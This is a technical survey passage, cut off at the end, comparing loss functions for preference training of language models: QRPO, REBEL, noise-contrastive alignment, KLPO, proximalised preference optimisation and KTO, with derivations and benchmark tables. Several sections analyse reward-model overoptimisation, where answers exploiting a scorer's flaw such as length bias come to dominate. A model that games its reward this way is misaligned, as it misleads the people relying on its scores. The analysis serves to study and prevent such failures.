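Nvidia used the method on Nemotron-4 340B in 2024, after a first stage of DPO. According to Viano and colleagues, the data comprised 300,000 examples, with only a loose quality filter on the preferred answers. They report that Nvidia found poor preferred answers did no harm because their ratings were low. Part of the reason is that a bad answer that narrowly beats a worse one has a small target gap.

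More recent Nemotron reports describe reinforcement learning on fresh samples instead. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) lists supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning in many environments at once, and reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), with scores from a reward model in the human-feedback stage. Both remove the KL penalty, the only term that tied the policy to the reference. They also make only one update per batch of samples, so the probability ratio that GRPO normally clips is always 1 and clipping has no effect. Both reports attribute stable training and less loss of entropy to using only fresh samples.

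## Regression onto scalar rewards

Losses that use rating gaps need two answers to the same prompt, but much feedback scores only one, as when a user rates a single reply or a piece of code passes 87 of 100 tests. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) can learn from such scores, but the policy must keep generating answers during training. In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) instead train the policy on a fixed dataset of single scored answers, using a squared loss that gives every answer a finite target.

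### A constant that no longer cancels

The obstacle is the constant Z in the equation behind direct preference optimisation (DPO):

β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) = r(x, y) − β · log Z(x)

DPO compares two answers to the same prompt, so Z cancels. With a single answer, Z remains, and a trainer must know its value to fit the log-ratio to the right-hand side.

Z is the average of exp(r/β) over answers from the reference policy, and rare, very high rewards dominate that average. Suppose rewards are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and β = 0.1. The answers that contribute most to Z score about ten standard deviations above the mean, and the reference policy produces one that good about once in 10²³ samples. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that a usable estimate needs about e¹⁰⁰ samples per prompt, which is over 10⁴³ (they round it to 10⁴⁰). With ten samples,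 the estimate of β · log Z is typically near 1.3, while the true value is 5.

### Rewards as quantiles

Their solution is to replace the reward by its quantile q, the share of the reference's answers to the same prompt that score no higher. A quarter of the reference's answers have a quantile below 0.25 and half have one below 0.5, so q is uniform between 0 and 1 for any prompt and any continuous reward. Z is then a simple integral with the same value for every prompt:

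Z = ∫₀¹ exp(t/β) dt = β · (e^(1/β) − 1)

Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO) puts this value into the optimality equation and squares the difference between the two sides:

( q − β · log Z − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) )²

At β = 0.1, Z is about 2,203 and β · log Z is 0.770. The target log-ratio of an answer at the 90th percentile is (0.9 − 0.770)/0.1 = 1.30, and other answers have these targets:

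| Quantile of the answer | Target log-ratio | Effect on its probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.30 | 10 times higher |
| 0.9 | 1.30 | 3.7 times higher |
| 0.77 | 0 | Unchanged |
| 0.5 | −2.70 | 15 times lower |
| 0 | −7.70 | 2,200 times lower |

Because q stays between 0 and 1, every target is finite and the loss has no degenerate optimum. No answer's probability can rise by more than a factor of about 1/β, which limits how far one answer can crowd out the others. The optimal policy gives 63% of its probability to the top-scoring fraction β of the reference's answers, which is the top tenth when β = 0.1. Within that tenth, training changes the odds between two answers by at most a factor of 2.7. The reference can still cause diversity collapse, because two answers with the same quantile keep their original odds.

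These limits are meaningless in practice when β is very small. At β = 0.0003, the smallest value in the chat experiments, the top 0.03% of answers get 63% of the probability. A median answer has a target log-ratio of −1,659, which is finite but makes its probability effectively zero.

### What the quantile discards

The transform keeps the order of the scores but not the distances between them. If the reference produces the four blue-sky answers equally often, their ratings of 9, 8, 4 and 1 become quantiles of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. Ratings of 9.0, 8.9, 8.8 and 8.7 would give the same quantiles.

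The method also discards the overall level of the scores. On a prompt that the reference always answers badly, the least bad answers still become up to ten times as likely. The policy learns from each answer's rank among the reference's own answers, although Matrenok and colleagues describe their method as learning from absolute rewards. They acknowledge that this rank becomes less informative once the policy is much better than the reference, and suggest updating the reference between rounds.

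Such updates weaken the regularisation faster than the paper implies. Its rule that N rounds at strength β match one round at β/N holds for a fixed reward, but quantiles change when the reference does. At β = 0.1, each round can make the best answer ten times as likely, so two rounds can make it a hundred times as likely. A single round at β = 0.05 can make it only 20 times as likely.

Ties between scores make the formula for Z wrong. Suppose the reference solves a problem 20% of the time and the reward is 1 or 0. Wrong answers then have a quantile of 0.8, and the formula gives them a target log-ratio of 0.30 at β = 0.1, so training would make wrong answers more likely. Matrenok and colleagues derive a separate Z for rewards with few possible values, which gives targets of −0.82 for wrong answers and 1.18 for right ones. They leave testing it to future work.

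Developers can reshape the reward by applying any increasing function f to the quantile q, as long as the average of exp(f(t)/β) for t between 0 and 1 is finite. With f(q) = log q, the optimum is the policy that writes 1/β + 1 answers and keeps the best. In preliminary tests, the logarithm did slightly worse than the plain quantile. When β is small, all smooth functions with a finite, positive slope at q = 1 have nearly the same optimum once β is rescaled to match the slope, because only quantiles near 1 matter.

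In practice the trainer estimates q by scoring a few reference answers to each prompt before training. With one reference answer, the estimate is either 0 or 1. An answer at the 90th percentile then gets a target of 2.30 nine times in ten and −7.70 otherwise, which averages to the correct 1.30. The noise therefore does little harm if the policy averages over similar examples. A policy flexible enough to memorise each answer would fit the noise instead, much as DPO fits a single judge's verdict, although the target, unlike DPO's, would still be finite.

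### Results on chat and code

For the chat experiments, Matrenok and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter Llama and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, neither of which had been through reinforcement learning. The prompts came from Magpie-Air and UltraFeedback, and a reward model called ArmoRM scored the answers. QRPO's rivals were DPO, SimPO and REBEL (which fits differences between rewards). Each method had the same budget of 225 trained models. The table gives length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2:

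| Training | Llama, Magpie-Air | Llama, UltraFeedback | Mistral, Magpie-Air | Mistral, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | 18.1% | 27.6% | 27.2% |
| DPO | 47.7% | 39.4% | 42.1% | 38.8% |
| REBEL | 46.3% | 39.5% | 40.7% | 31.5% |
| SimPO | 49.2% | 47.0% | 44.0% | 38.8% |
| QRPO | 50.6% | 49.8% | 44.4% | 38.8% |

QRPO was ahead on Llama and about level with SimPO on Mistral. Each result comes from one training run, so the gaps of one to three points could be partly due to chance.

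On LeetCode programming problems, where the reward is the share of tests passed, QRPO raised the Llama model's average from 20.9% to 32.7%, compared with 30.2% for DPO, 26.1% for REBEL and 22.3% for SimPO. The lead over DPO is uncertain because each half of the held-out problems contains only about 114 problems, and on the half used to choose settings, DPO scored 31.7% and QRPO 31.6%.

Using scores directly may also reduce length bias. On the Llama model trained with Magpie-Air, the implicit rewards of DPO and SimPO rose with the length of the answer, while those of QRPO and REBEL showed no such trend. ArmoRM's designers had trained it to resist length bias, and Matrenok and colleagues suggest that converting its scores to hard labels loses this benefit.

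Early stopping was an important part of the regularisation in QRPO, as it is in DPO. The best QRPO runs used β between 0.0003 and 0.003, and the selected checkpoints came from 21% or 42% of the way through a single pass over the data. Matrenok and colleagues report that training with a small β improved the model quickly at first but later damaged it sharply. The loss's finite optimum therefore probably wasn't what kept these chat models usable.

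### REBEL: subtracting one reward from another

Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, dealt with Z by keeping the pair and dropping the verdict. Their loss for two scored answers is

( βd − [ r(x, y) − r(x, y′) ] )²

where d is the log-ratio gap. This is also the loss that Fisch and colleagues use to distil a reward model into a policy. REBEL applies it in rounds: the current policy writes one or both answers, a reward model scores them, and the updated policy becomes the next round's reference. PPO's value model and clipping are no longer needed.

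If each round reached its exact optimum, REBEL would match the classical procedure of mirror descent. Gao and colleagues use this link to prove that average reward approaches the best possible at a rate of 1/T over T rounds. The link also suggests that the policy could collapse over many rounds. The target gap is finite in any one round, but the gaps add up as the reference moves, and the loss has no term that ties the policy to the model it started from.

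Gao and colleagues report that REBEL beat PPO and DPO at summarising Reddit posts with a 6.9-billion-parameter model. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a length-controlled win rate of 30.1% on AlpacaEval 2 after REBEL training. Matrenok and colleagues ran REBEL for a single round with a fixed reference, so they did not test it in its original form.

### Noise-contrastive alignment: fixing the level

Because REBEL's loss contains only a difference, it cannot stop both answers from losing probability together. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, study this problem with two losses for K rated answers. Both turn the ratings into weights that sum to 1:

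w_i = exp(r_i/α) / Σ exp(r_j/α)

where α sets how strongly the ratings count. InfoNCA, the first loss, treats these weights as the correct probabilities in a multiple-choice question and fits the policy's implicit rewards s_i to them:

−Σ w_i · log( exp(s_i) / Σ exp(s_j) )

This is the DPO loss when there are two answers and α is close to zero. For any α above zero, the target gap between two answers is finite and equals their rating gap divided by α, but the loss does not fix the overall level.

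NCA, the second loss, treats each answer separately:

−Σ [ w_i · log σ(s_i) + (1/K) · log σ(−s_i) ]

The first term raises s_i, the second lowers it, and they balance at s_i = log(K · w_i). For the blue-sky ratings of 9, 8, 4 and 1 with α = 1, the targets are 1.07, 0.07, −3.93 and −6.93. The best answer's weight is never below 1/K, so its target is never negative, and the loss directly opposes likelihood displacement.

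NCA obtains this level by estimating Z from the K answers, the kind of small-sample estimate that QRPO was designed to avoid. With four answers, this estimate caps every target at log 4 = 1.39, however much better one answer is. Hard labels also bring back part of the degenerate optimum. Pairwise NCA gives the winner a finite implicit reward of 0.69, but it still pushes the loser's probability to zero.

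Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on data with four rated answers per prompt. The model scored 7.63 out of 10 on MT-bench when trained with InfoNCA and 7.52 with NCA. With DPO, it scored 7.34 using one pair per prompt and 7.38 using all six pairs. Most of the gain therefore came from using the ratings rather than from training on more answers. When only pairs were available, NCA, which kept the probability of the preferred answers from falling, did better than DPO on mathematics and coding.

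### One equation for several methods

Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, a theoretical paper revised in October 2026, derives several of these methods from one condition:

β · log( π*(z|h) / μ(z|h) ) = f(h, z) − c(h)

Here h is a context, z is an outcome (a whole answer or a single token), f is any signal of quality, and c is β · log Z. The policy μ that generated the data replaces the frozen reference. Zhang's method, KL-Regularized Policy Optimization (KLPO), fits this condition by least squares.

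The choice of μ suits training systems in which some machines generate answers while others update the model. By the time a long answer is finished, the model has usually changed. PPO's ratio of new to old probabilities can then become extreme, so PPO clips it. KLPO uses only the logarithm of the ratio, so a ratio of 22,000 enters the loss as about 10.

Z remains an obstacle, and Zhang's main device is to treat c as an unknown intercept, as in ordinary regression. The best-fitting value is

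c = (average of f under μ) + β · KL(μ ‖ π)

For two equally likely answers with rewards of 1 and 0 and β = 1, the average reward is 0.5 and the KL term at the optimum is 0.12. Their sum, 0.62, is exactly log Z. The optimum is unknown during training, so the KL term uses the current policy instead, and the intercept approaches its exact value as the policy nears the optimum.

Earlier methods differ in their signal and in how they handle c:

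| Method | Signal f | Treatment of c |
|---|---|---|
| REBEL | Reward of an answer | Cancels between two answers |
| Self-Play Preference Optimization | Win rate of an answer | Set to ½ |
| General Preference Optimization | Preference score of an answer | Set to 0 |
| Bellman Policy Optimization | Advantage of a token | Becomes a KL term, then approximated |

QRPO fits the same scheme, although Zhang does not cite it: its signal is the quantile, and c is known exactly.

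A wrong constant can make the targets impossible to meet. Suppose two equally likely answers have win rates of 0.75 and 0.25, and β = 0.1. The exact value of c, about 0.68, gives target probabilities of 99.3% and 0.7%. Setting c to ½ instead gives targets of 609% and 4%. REBEL avoids this error because its constant cancels, but this leaves the overall level undetermined.

### Agents that use tools

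An agent's answer mixes its own tokens with output that the policy does not control, from searches, programs and other tools. Regression on whole answers can then set a target that no policy can reach. In Zhang's example, the agent has only one available action, which earns a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability. Because the action is forced, its log-ratio must be 0, but at β = 0.1 the condition for whole answers sets a target of 0.69 after a success and −9.31 after a failure.

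KLPO therefore works token by token for agents. The signal is the token's advantage, meaning how much it changes the expected final reward, and in the example this is zero. Estimating advantages normally requires a value model, but Zhang proves that the final reward R can replace them. The update multiplies two factors:

- R − β · (log-ratio of the token), which shrinks as the policy approaches its target.
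- The direction that makes the token more likely, minus the average of that direction over all the tokens the sampler might have chosen at that point.

Subtracting the average ensures that randomness later in the episode, including unpredictable tool outputs, adds noise but no bias. One attempt per prompt is then enough, whereas GRPO needs a group of attempts, which is slow when a single episode takes minutes. Computing the exact average requires the sampler's probabilities for its whole vocabulary at every token. Estimating it from a few extra tokens drawn from the sampler keeps the update correct on average. Recording only the most probable tokens is simpler but introduces bias.

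The paper's results are theorems, and Zhang leaves large-scale experiments to future work. The theorems guarantee a finite target relative to the latest sampler, but the sampler changes during training, so the objective does not limit the total distance from the original model. The theorems also assume that the data eventually include every possible answer. A real sampler that almost never generates good answers produces no targets for them, so coverage collapse remains possible.

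### Answers that nobody scored

The main objection to all these methods is that a regression target applies only to answers in the dataset. Zhang's analysis shows how much the probabilities of other answers can vary. If the constant is exact, the loss fixes the probability of each scored answer, and therefore the total probability of the unscored answers, but not how that total is divided among them. If the constant cancels or is fitted, the loss fixes only the ratios between the probabilities of scored answers.

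Suppose the reference policy gives answers A and B a probability of 10% each, and their reward quantiles are 0.9 and 0.5. At β = 0.1, QRPO's targets are 36.8% for A and 0.7% for B, which leaves 62.5% for all other answers, possibly including gibberish. REBEL, fitted to the same quantiles, requires only that A be 55 times as likely as B, so A could fall to 0.1% without raising the loss if B fell in proportion.

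QRPO's advantage depends on a large β. At β = 0.01, only answers above the 95th percentile have positive targets. A's target probability is then about 0.05%, so minimising the loss means reducing a good answer's probability to almost zero. In theory that probability should move to even better answers, but the policy can't learn from the loss which answers those are unless the dataset includes some.

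Matrenok and colleagues observed this pattern in a dataset where the average quantile was 0.91 for preferred answers and 0.45 for rejected ones. Preferred answers gained probability and rejected ones lost it when β was 0.1, but both lost probability when β was 0.01 or less. They write that the small-β regime "relies entirely on implicit generalization" to find better answers, and they link it to the later damage. They recommend a larger β and several rounds with fresh samples for models that must do many tasks, although their highest chat scores came from the small-β regime.

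### Errors in the scores

The second part of the objection is that the policy learns the scorer's mistakes along with its judgements. The quantile transform helps with isolated errors. If a reward model gives one nonsensical answer a score of 50 when ordinary answers score between 0 and 1, REBEL at β = 0.1 sets a target log-ratio gap of about 500 in favour of the nonsensical answer. Under QRPO, that answer can become at most ten times as likely. A wrong hard label is worse than either case, because DPO's target for it is infinite.

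Systematic errors are more dangerous. Suppose 1% of the reference's answers exploit a flaw in the reward model and outscore all the others. Their share at QRPO's optimum rises to 9.5% with β = 0.1, 63% with β = 0.01 and 99.995% with β = 0.001. This is reward-model overoptimisation, and a finite optimum only determines how far it goes. ArmoRM had such a flaw. Despite its training, it favoured longer answers when they differed from the data its designers had used, so Matrenok and colleagues had to correct for length when choosing their models. The Llama model trained with QRPO on UltraFeedback won 65.6% of raw comparisons but 49.8% after AlpacaEval's length correction, which suggests that it had learned to write longer answers.

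Quantiles can also magnify small scoring errors where many answers have similar scores. Some LeetCode tests check cases that the problem never specified. If 30% of the reference model's solutions pass every test, a correct solution that fails one such test scores 0.99, but its quantile is only 0.7. At β = 0.1, its target probability is half its probability under the reference model. At β = 0.01, the value that gave the best LeetCode result, its target log-ratio is about −25.

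## Proximalised preference optimisation for pairwise, binary and scalar feedback

Quantile reward policy optimisation sets a separate target for each answer, but direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not, so the DPO loss stays the same if training makes both answers in a pair a thousand times less likely. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, trace this problem to one part of the DPO loss, which trainers normally compute on too few answers. Their fix also lets trainers use the same loss for pairs, single approvals and ratings.

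### Where the lost probability goes

Razin and colleagues tested likelihood displacement (a fall in the probability of preferred answers) with one-token answers to prompts from Persona, a dataset of statements that a model must agree or disagree with. They fine-tuned each model on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on a single prompt, and repeated this for ten prompts. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but other spellings of "yes" became more likely, which is harmless. Training it to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" lowered the probability of "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39, and the tokens that became more likely included "No" and "Never".

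A model scores each token by multiplying a hidden state, a vector that summarises the text so far, by a vector for that token. A DPO step moves the hidden state in the direction of the winner's vector minus the loser's. If the two tokens have similar meanings, the subtraction removes much of what they share, and the step may raise a third token's score more than the winner's. For example, if "No" is the winner and "Never" is the loser, the subtraction removes most of the negative meaning, so "Yes" can gain probability.

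For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the hidden states. They summed the states along each answer, took the inner product of the two sums, and subtracted the squared norm of the preferred answer's sum. They trained models on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores. Preferred answers lost more probability in sets with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring sets. Edit distance, which earlier work had suggested as a warning sign, did not predict displacement.

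The score also helps to explain the refusal test, in which DPO cut the refusal rate of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. The models had written both answers in each pair, and for over 70% of prompts both were refusals, so training mostly taught them to prefer one refusal to another. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised refusal rates instead.

Displacement is easy to miss because progress is commonly measured by how often the policy's implicit rewards rank the preferred answer higher. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that this ranking accuracy can improve while both answers lose probability. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes two further patterns: probability concentrates on outputs the model already favoured, and the probability of already unlikely answers falls disproportionately.

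### Splitting the DPO loss in two

Suppose the answers to a prompt come from a distribution μ, and a share p of judges prefers y to y′. With h as the implicit reward gap between them, the average DPO loss on the pair is −p · log σ(h) − (1 − p) · log σ(−h). Since log σ(h) − log σ(−h) = h, this equals

−(p − ½) · h − ½ log σ(h) − ½ log σ(−h)

The gap h is one implicit reward minus another. Averaging over all pairs therefore gives each answer's implicit reward a weight of

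s(y) = (average win rate of y) − ½

The two logarithms that remain contain no preference label. Apart from a constant, they are the KL divergence between a fair coin and a coin that lands heads with probability σ(h), which simplifies to log cosh(h/2). After halving and dropping constants, the DPO loss is

−β · E[ s(y) · log π(y) ] + ½ · E[ log cosh(h/2) ]

Guo and colleagues prove the same result by comparing gradients. They call the first term the optimiser and the second the regulariser.

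The split also helps explain the degenerate optimum under hard labels. On a single pair, a hard label widens the gap h with a gradient of constant magnitude ½. The regulariser pulls h back towards zero with a gradient of magnitude ½ · |tanh(h/2)|, which approaches ½ but never reaches it, so h keeps growing.

### One score per answer

The optimiser needs only one number for each answer, and that number need not come from comparisons. An approval or disapproval can count as +½ or −½. A rating can serve after the trainer subtracts the average rating for the prompt. For the four blue-sky answers, counting a comparison of an answer with itself as half a win, the scores are:

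| Feedback | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking A, B, C, D | +0.375 | +0.125 | −0.125 | −0.375 |
| Approval of A and B only | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Ratings of 9, 8, 4 and 1, divided by ten | +0.35 | +0.25 | −0.15 | −0.45 |

Approvals can express that A and B are both good, which a comparison between them cannot.

The scores in every row average zero, as the theory requires. But binary datasets often have only one answer per prompt, and subtracting the average from a single score always leaves zero. For such data Guo and colleagues use the label itself as the score, so their theorems do not strictly cover this case.

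### Why labelled pairs leave the level open

Because the scores average zero, lowering every labelled answer's log-probability by the same amount leaves the optimiser term unchanged. Only the regulariser can determine their absolute level. It can be computed without labels, so in principle it could compare every possible answer with every other. Standard DPO computes it only on the labelled pairs, where it also depends only on the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities.

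Guo and colleagues therefore restore the full regulariser, with μ giving every possible answer some weight, and multiply it by a new coefficient α. They prove that if this loss has an optimum, every answer y satisfies

α · E[ σ( r(y) − r(y′) ) − ½ ] = ( μ̂(y) / μ(y) ) · ŝ(y)

Here r is the implicit reward at the optimum, the average is over answers y′ from μ, μ̂(y) is the share of y in the labelled data, and ŝ(y) is the estimated score of y. The left side is the policy's implied win rate for y, minus one half. The right side is the estimated score, weighted more heavily when y has more labels than expected under μ.

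The right side is zero for unlabelled answers, which have μ̂ = 0, and for tied answers, which have ŝ = 0. The left side always increases with r(y), so only one value of r(y) can make it zero. All unlabelled and tied answers must therefore have the same ratio C of policy probability to reference probability. Answers end with ratios above C if their scores are positive and below C if their scores are negative.

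This corollary rules out the drift towards gibberish, because the trained policy keeps the reference policy's odds between any two unseen answers. The ratios average 1 under the reference policy, so the answer with the highest ratio must gain probability, but a moderately good answer can still lose probability to a better one. Correct unseen answers lose the same proportion of their probability as wrong ones.

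### The hyper response

Summing over every possible answer is infeasible, so in proximalised preference optimisation (PRO), Guo and colleagues group all unlabelled answers into a single "hyper response" H, whose probability is 1 minus the total probability of the labelled answers. The regulariser then compares only the labelled answers and H, which adds almost no computation. They prove that the optimum gives each labelled answer the same probability as the full regulariser would. The method is unrelated to Preference Ranking Optimization, which is also abbreviated PRO.

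An optimum exists only if α is large enough. As an answer's probability approaches zero, the optimiser's gain and the regulariser's penalty both grow in proportion to the logarithm of that probability, so the penalty must grow faster. For pairs, α ≥ 1/η² is sufficient, where η is the share of μ that falls on labelled answers. Guo and colleagues set η = 2/3 and α = 2.25. The loss for one pair then reduces to the DPO loss plus two artificial ties, one between the winner and H and one between the loser and H.

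Take the earlier example of displacement, in which A and B start at 40% each, the data contain one verdict for A, and β = 1. At the optimum, the policy's predicted win rates for A must add up to its one win and half a win for the tie:

σ( r(A) − r(B) ) + σ( r(A) − r(H) ) = 1.5

The solution puts A's implicit reward 0.76 above that of H and B's 0.76 below it. The resulting policy compares with the reference and the displaced policy as follows:

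| Policy | A | B | All other answers | DPO loss | Loss with the two ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.69 | 2.08 |
| Displaced | 10% | 0.1% | 89.9% | 0.01 | 5.26 |
| Proximalised optimum | 68.7% | 15.1% | 16.1% | 0.20 | 1.73 |

DPO's loss is lowest for the displaced policy, but the ties reverse that order. In this example, any α above 1.125 gives a finite optimum, and doubling α from 2.25 to 4.5 shrinks the gap between A and B from 1.51 to 0.69.

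A finite optimum still allows diversity collapse. At β = 0.1 the implicit rewards are the same, but the log-ratios are ten times larger. A then gets 99.97%, and all the unseen answers, including any that are as good as A, together get 0.03%.

The hyper response also gives less protection in practice than in this example. A 100-token answer with an average log-probability of −1 per token has a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰, so H holds practically all the probability both before and after training. Guo and colleagues therefore fix the implicit reward of H at zero in all their experiments. The ties then anchor each labelled answer to its reference probability, which opposes a fall in the winner's probability. But the loss does not limit how probability moves between answers inside H, which would include the harmful answers in the refusal test. Guo and colleagues argue that most unseen answers start with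 such low probabilities that moderate increases are unlikely to matter, but their experiments do not include a refusal test of this kind.

### Results by type of feedback

The experiments used a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback. The binary data came from splitting each pair into one desired and one undesired answer. The baselines were DPO, noise-contrastive alignment (NCA) and Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, a method that learns from answers labelled individually as desired or undesired.

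On Pythia, with β = 0.1 throughout, DPO's answers became much longer during training while their win rate, as judged by DeepSeek-V3, fell. Under Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, average length also rose, from 113.6 to 235.6, and the win rate fell by 6.64 points. Both measures stayed roughly level under proximalised optimisation. On Mistral, DPO's implicit rewards for preferred answers first rose and then declined steadily, while those of proximalised optimisation and NCA stayed positive.

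The best results for Mistral over a range of β were:

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | MT-bench | IFEval | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.4% | 5.52 | 19.2 | 61.8 |
| Kahneman–Tversky | 17.4% | 5.98 | 25.7 | 55.4 |
| NCA | 17.2% | 6.03 | 26.4 | 58.6 |
| Proximalised, pairs | 20.2% | 6.06 | 29.0 | 61.3 |
| Proximalised, binary | 20.5% | 6.06 | 30.1 | 59.8 |

The largest gain over DPO was on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions about format. Binary labels worked about as well as pairs, although they contain less information about each comparison.

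The harshest test discarded 99% of the desired answers in the Anthropic data, leaving about one for every 100 undesired. With settings tuned on the full data, proximalised optimisation won only 5.6% of comparisons and Kahneman–Tversky optimisation 22.6%, and both models produced repetitive nonsense. Raising β tenfold or a hundredfold did not help. Raising α did:

| Data | α = 10 | α = 17.5 | α = 25 |
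|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of desired answers kept | 35.2% | 57.2% | 52.0% |
| 1% of undesired answers kept | 50.6% | 47.8% | 47.9% |

The shape of log cosh explains the difference. β determines how quickly the regulariser's pull, relative to the optimiser's, rises as answers move away from the reference, while α determines its maximum. If that maximum is low, thousands of undesired examples can outweigh the regulariser at any β.

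The 57.2% exceeds the 53.4% that the same method reached on the full, balanced data. That comparison favours the small dataset, because the default α of 2.5 was chosen to match the pairwise version's performance, not by searching for the best value. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation has no parameter equivalent to α, so its failure here still shows a practical advantage of having one.

The differences were smaller with ratings. Proximalised optimisation averaged 39.1 over six benchmarks and NCA averaged 38.4 when using all four rated answers per prompt. With two answers, they averaged 38.2 and 37.8. The pairwise version had reached 38.6, so the ratings added little.

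Guo and colleagues expect the regulariser to preserve diversity, because it becomes infinite as any answer's probability approaches zero, but they leave this to future research. The low β in some runs is a reason to doubt that it does. The best value for binary data on Pythia was 0.003. If the pairwise targets of ±0.76 applied at that β, the log-ratios would be about ±250. The loser's probability would effectively be zero, and a winner with an initial probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰ could never reach its target. In that case, much of the regularisation must come from early stopping or the small learning rate.

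### Adding a supervised loss

A simpler remedy is to keep DPO and add the loss from supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, derive this combination, which they call Regularized Preference Optimization, from a contest between the policy and a pessimistic reward model. The reward model must fit the recorded preferences, but it also tries to minimise the policy's advantage over a baseline, such as the preferred answers in the data. For any given reward r, the best KL-regularised policy has a value of β · log Z. Subtracting the baseline answer's reward leaves

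β · log Z − r(y) = −β · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

This is the supervised loss on y, apart from a constant. The contest therefore reduces to

DPO loss + ηβ · E[ −log π(y_w) ]

where η is a new weight, unrelated to the η of Guo and colleagues. The accompanying theorem says that the policy's shortfall in reward shrinks in proportion to 1/√N with N comparisons, even if the data cover only the policy it has to match. It assumes that rewards lie in a fixed range, which excludes the infinite gaps that hard labels otherwise produce.

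Without that limit, the supervised loss prevents displacement but not the degenerate optimum. In an example from the paper, the reference policy gives three answers probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10%, and the data contain one comparison, which prefers the first answer to the second. DPO permits a policy that gives the first and third answers 50% each. With the supervised term, the optimum gives the first answer 100%, so every unseen answer gets zero probability, whether good or bad.

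On two 7-billion-parameter models, the extra term kept the preferred answers' probability notably higher than DPO did. The combined method beat DPO in 56% and 54% of comparisons, but each figure comes from only 150 prompts, too few to distinguish it from chance. Length-controlled AlpacaEval scores rose from 21.2% to 23.3% on one model and from 15.4% to 15.5% on the other. In Razin and colleagues' refusal test, a supervised term also prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering the data raised the refusal rate more. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still cites that result when it calls displacement a critical problem.

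DPO-Positive (Pal et al., 2024) works similarly, but only when the preferred answer is less likely than under the reference policy. It then adds a penalty inside DPO's sigmoid. Otherwise, the loss is ordinary DPO, and a hard label still drives the losing answer's probability towards zero.

### Kahneman–Tversky optimisation

Users often click thumbs up or down on a single answer, which provides no pairs at all. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, built a loss for such data from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. If ℓ is the log-ratio of an answer, the loss is

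λ_D · [ 1 − σ( β(ℓ − z₀) ) ] for a desirable answer

λ_U · [ 1 − σ( β(z₀ − ℓ) ) ] for an undesirable one

The weights λ_D and λ_U can compensate for unequal numbers of desirable and undesirable answers. The reference point z₀ estimates the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy. Trainers obtain it with little computation by matching prompts with answers to other prompts in the same batch and averaging the log-ratios. If the policy raises the probability of desirable answers through a crude change that affects all answers, z₀ rises too and the loss does not improve.

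The loss has a separate term for each answer, so a desirable answer cannot lose probability without raising the loss. But training treats z₀ as a constant, so an undesirable answer's loss keeps falling as its probability approaches zero. The log-ratio ℓ can also grow without limit when users disagree. If 70% of users approve of an answer and the weights are equal, its average loss is 0.7 − 0.4 · σ(β(ℓ − z₀)), which keeps falling as ℓ grows. If users instead split 70/30 between two answers, DPO would settle at a finite gap between their log-ratios.

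The method is restrained in practice because its gradient, again like that of the Mallows loss, vanishes in both directions. Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as protection against wrong labels, but warn that it can also make training ignore correct labels that are hard to learn. Guo and colleagues suspect that the vanishing gradient caused the decline in their Pythia run, because if other updates had made a good answer unlikely, the gradient would have been too small to recover it.

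In Ethayarajh and colleagues' tests, the method matched or beat DPO on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters. A Mistral-based model trained with it on UltraFeedback scored 53.5% on GSM8K, compared with 40.0% for DPO, and still scored 50.0% when trained on only one answer from each pair. Removing z₀ lowered the score by 4 points. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model still outperformed DPO after the researchers discarded up to 90% of the desirable answers and raised λ_D to compensate.

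These results conflict with Guo and colleagues' weaker ones, and the learning rate may partly explain why. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend 5 × 10⁻⁶ because their method needs two to ten times DPO's rate, whereas Guo and colleagues trained every method at 5 × 10⁻⁷. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) has since adapted Ethayarajh and colleagues' method to models that generate text by diffusion.

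### Learning from rejections alone

Some tasks produce only failures at first, such as a programming problem that the model cannot yet solve. Training only to make failed answers less likely is dangerous, because log π has no lower limit and the objective does not specify which answers should become more likely. Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024) derive the term this objective lacks in the Google DeepMind paper *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both*.

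They start from an ideal policy proportional to π_ref(y) · P(accept | y), which keeps the reference policy's answers in proportion to their chance of acceptance. Fitting a policy to this ideal means maximising the average of P(accept | y) · log π(y) over reference samples. Replacing P(accept) with 1 − P(reject) splits that average in two. One part is the average of log π(y) over all reference samples, which is −KL(π_ref ‖ π) plus a constant. The other subtracts log π(y) for the rejected samples. The complete objective, to be maximised, is

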